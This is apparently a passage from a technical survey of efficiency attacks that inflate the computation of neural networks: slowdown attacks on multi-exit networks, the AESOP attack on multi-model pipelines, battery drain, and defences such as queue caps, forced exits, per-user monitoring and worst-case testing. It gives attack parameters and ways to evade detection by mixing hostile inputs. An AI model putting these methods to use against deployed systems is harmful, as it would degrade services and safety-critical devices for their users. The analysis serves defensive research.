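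A system that must never be late has to allow time for a full pass, because some ordinary inputs use every layer. Disabling the exits can't make such a system miss a deadline unless inputs also wait in a queue. The risk is greater for systems that tolerate an occasional late answer. If one frame in twenty is normally late, a vehicle may manage by reusing the previous result, but it can't keep reusing old results for long if every frame is late. For this reason, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how many deadlines a system misses in a row and how long it takes to recover.

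Batteries have no such threshold, since every extra operation drains them. If the network's average computation rises from 0.57 to 1, the battery lasts 57% as long when the network uses all of the device's energy, and 73% as long when it uses half. Attacks that lengthen a model's output can do more damage. In an example from Rathnasuriya and colleagues, 300 attacked translations used 30% of a phone's battery, compared with 1% for ordinary ones.

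### AESOP: choosing which models run next

The limit of one full pass applies to a single network. Many systems connect several models, and the output of one determines which models run next and how many times. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked five such pipelines by altering the first model's input image.

In one traffic-monitoring pipeline, a detector finds people and cars in each frame, then sends each person to a face recognizer and each car to a license-plate reader. If the detector finds neither, processing stops. In a realistic version of the pipeline, reading a plate takes about 332 billion FLOPs and recognizing a face about 10 billion, so falsely detecting a car adds much more computation than falsely detecting a person.

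AESOP first chooses the most promising route through the pipeline. It gives each model a score:

score = attacked cost / normal cost − 1

A model's workload here includes the number of items it passes on. A route's score is the sum of its models' scores, because false detections can add work at every later stage. AESOP then searches for a change to the image that raises the workload of the highest-scoring route, weighting each model by its share of the route's score. If two models score 30 and 10, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The search takes 400 steps and may change each color value by up to 4% of its range.

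The table compares AESOP with the best of three attacks that target only the detector. All figures are multiples of the normal value.

| Pipeline | FLOPs, best detector attack | FLOPs, AESOP | Response time, AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103× | 329× | 303× |
| Wildlife monitoring | 22× | 2,028× | 419× |
| Smart home | 7.5× | 870× | 2.0× |
| Expressway surveillance | 117× | 2,407× | 263× |
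| Missing-child alerts | 112× | 622× | 4.9× |

These pipelines used models with untrained weights, so the figures show how work can multiply between models, but not how large the effect would be in a working system. The smart-home and missing-child pipelines end in a large language model that takes most of the normal running time, which keeps the slowdown small. Li and colleagues argue that the amount of computation would still grow by two to three orders of magnitude, but their FLOP counts apparently leave out the language model. The smart-home pipeline's normal count is 3.25 billion FLOPs per image, but a language model with 70 billion weights, the size they mention, needs about 140 billion for a single token.

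The traffic figures also need correcting, because they match results that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for a version of the attack that they forced through the face recognizer. The route AESOP selects, through the plate reader, raised FLOPs 983-fold but response time only 87-fold. Falsely detected people caused less computation but a longer delay, because the many small face-recognition jobs ran mostly one after another. The best route therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to cause missed deadlines or increase computation.

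### What happened in a more realistic pipeline

Li and colleagues also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models. On ten ordinary images, the plate reader ran six times and the pipeline processed 0.578 images per second. On ten attacked images, the plate reader ran 9,315 times and the rate fell to 0.006 per second.

In a mix of attacked and ordinary images, one attacked image in a hundred cut the pipeline's rate from 0.662 to 0.319 images per second, more than doubling the time needed for all hundred. Ten in a hundred cut it to 0.037. By comparison, in a multi-exit network that uses 57% of its full computation on average, an attacked image takes less than twice the computation of an ordinary one.

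Raising the detector's confidence threshold barely helped, because AESOP produces false detections with high confidence. Limiting the length of the queues between models helped much more. This limit and batch processing together raised the rate on attacked images to 0.354 per second, but the pipeline dropped 96.7% of the requests to the plate reader.

Li and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that a real system would fail to record about 96% of passing vehicles during an attack, because nearly all the dropped requests were for cars that did not exist. Real cars would be lost at the same rate only if their requests were as likely to reach a full queue as those for nonexistent cars. A separate limit for each frame might protect the other frames, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

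### Limits on work

A queue limit works without recognizing an attack, but what it protects depends on where it is placed. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it. An admission cap restricts how much work the stage does, while an emission cap protects later stages but may take effect after the stage has already done all its work.

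Many object detectors, for example, first propose thousands of boxes and then delete those that overlap. Researchers tested a limit on the number of boxes left after this step. Under four attacks, lowering the limit from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes from 152–300 to 6–8. This helps the models that use the boxes, but it doesn't show that deleting overlaps took less time, because the limit applied only after that step. In text generation, a token limit restricts both the output and the work needed to produce it, because the model runs one more step for each token.

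TrackShield, a defense against SlowTrack, limits what enters the step that matches objects between frames. The limits alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds, and the complete defense cut it to 6.3 milliseconds. But the limits protected only that step. In a different tracker, which also compared the appearance of objects, the tracking stage took 10.94 seconds under attack, including 10.85 seconds of comparisons that ran before the protected step.

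An operator can also limit how much work each user causes. A defense against GateDrain gives each user a budget for sending images to the cloud and reserves capacity for logged-in users. An attacker can get around individual budgets by creating many accounts, so the defense also sets a total budget for users who have not logged in. In a test with many false accounts, this total budget cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cloud also refused 52.1% of honest requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. The devices had to answer those requests themselves, and accuracy on ordinary traffic fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

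### Forcing an exit at a deadline

A multi-exit network can limit its computation without refusing requests, because every exit produces a prediction. The operator sets a maximum depth or a deadline, and an input that hits that limit gets the prediction from the most recent exit it reached, however uncertain it is.

In the example where inputs use an average of 0.57 of a full pass's computation and the load is 80%, the servers can't be overloaded if no input uses more than 0.57 / 0.8, or about 0.71, of a full pass. The VGG-16 network that Kaya and colleagues studied had exits at 0.60 and 0.75 of a full pass. Making every remaining input stop at the 0.60 exit would keep the load at or below 84%, even if all the traffic were hostile.

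Forcing an exit limits the delay but causes errors. In that network, 16% of the Tiny ImageNet images were first classified correctly after the exit at 0.60, so a forced exit there would misclassify all of them. It would also prevent some destructive overthinking, which would offset part of the loss in accuracy.

Much of the accuracy lost to forced exits would probably be on difficult inputs from honest users. The network's accuracy on ordinary DeepSloth images is already low, so forced exits can't reduce it much. The version of the attack that preserves accuracy tries to keep the correct class slightly ahead at every exit, so a forced answer would often be right. An operator could spare honest users most of the time by forcing exits only when the queue grows long. Gu and colleagues propose a network with a guaranteed maximum depth per unit of time, but describe this kind of design as largely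 unexplored. They also warn that a fixed limit can reveal information, because an observer may be able to tell which inputs reached it.

### Watching for users who rarely exit early

Hong and colleagues suggested flagging users whose inputs rarely exit early. This avoids having to judge each input separately, which is unreliable. Rathnasuriya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize hostile inputs, and the classifiers were right between 51% and 85.6% of the time. If 1% of inputs were hostile and the best classifier was equally accurate on hostile and harmless inputs, fewer than 6% of the inputs it flagged would be hostile.

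Looking at many inputs from the same user gives a clearer signal of an attack, but how clear depends on the task. About 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images continue past MSDNet's first exit. If images are independent, the chance that five in a row do so is about 3 in 10 million. On Tiny ImageNet, 67% of ordinary images continue past the first exit, and even ten in a row would do so for about 2% of honest users. A real user's images are also not independent, since a camera in poor light may send difficult pictures all night.

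An attacker can avoid detection by mixing hostile images with ordinary ones. Suppose the operator flags CIFAR-10 users when more than 10% of their images continue past the first exit. Since about 96% of attacked images do so, an attacker could make about 5.5% of the images hostile without exceeding the limit. The monitor would still limit how much extra work each account could cause, but an attacker with many accounts could multiply that amount, as with individual budgets in the cloud.

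### Testing the worst case before deployment

An operator can also look for inputs that require a lot of computation before releasing a network. DeepPerform trains a generator to produce test inputs that bring an adaptive network close to its worst response time and energy use.

For a multi-exit network, the operator can measure the largest amount of computation more simply than with a generator, by setting the confidence threshold above 1 and running ordinary inputs. No probability can reach that threshold, so every input passes through all the layers and internal classifiers, and the test includes the overhead that the classifiers add. A generator is more useful for networks that drop tokens or skip layers, where it is harder to predict which input requires the most computation. The operator can also use it to find how small a change can cause a slowdown.

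Neither test guarantees a maximum response time. Heat, memory access and other programs on the same processor can all slow a network down, and a search may miss the worst input. The operator should therefore leave some spare capacity above the highest measured computing load.

### What the attacker pays

An attacker who changes each image separately does far more computation than the attack adds for the victim. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so DeepSloth's 30 steps per image take about as much as 90 forward passes. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, those steps add about 0.76 of a forward pass to the victim's work, a ratio of nearly 120 to 1.

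A reusable change takes the attacker less computation in the long run. Hong and colleagues made theirs in 12 steps on 250 images, which took about as much computation as 9,000 forward passes. On VGG-16, it adds roughly 0.15 of a pass per image, so the attacker would have to use it on about 60,000 images before the victim's extra computation exceeded the attacker's own.

These ratios matter to an attacker who wants to run up a victim's bill, but less to one who wants to stop a vehicle or drain a medical sensor's battery. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing costs in a common unit such as money, and including the attacker's failed attempts. The attacker's cost alone doesn't determine how serious a safety threat is, because someone may be willing to spend a lot to delay a single vehicle.

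### Evidence from deployed systems

The experiments in DeepSloth, WAFFLE, SAME and GateDrain ran on systems the researchers controlled, and Li and colleagues don't claim that anyone uses their realistic traffic pipeline. Rathnasuriya and colleagues list the lack of demonstrations on large production systems as a limitation of research on efficiency attacks generally.

Laboratory results may not carry over to deployed systems. Gu and colleagues describe an independent test in which four attacks on object detectors did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim used. That test did not cover early exits, but attacks on early exits also lost much of their effect when the attacker lacked access to the victim's network.

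The evidence is stronger for attacks that make a model process or generate more text. In one demonstration, researchers raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This shows that attackers can slow a commercial service, but it provides little evidence about early exits.
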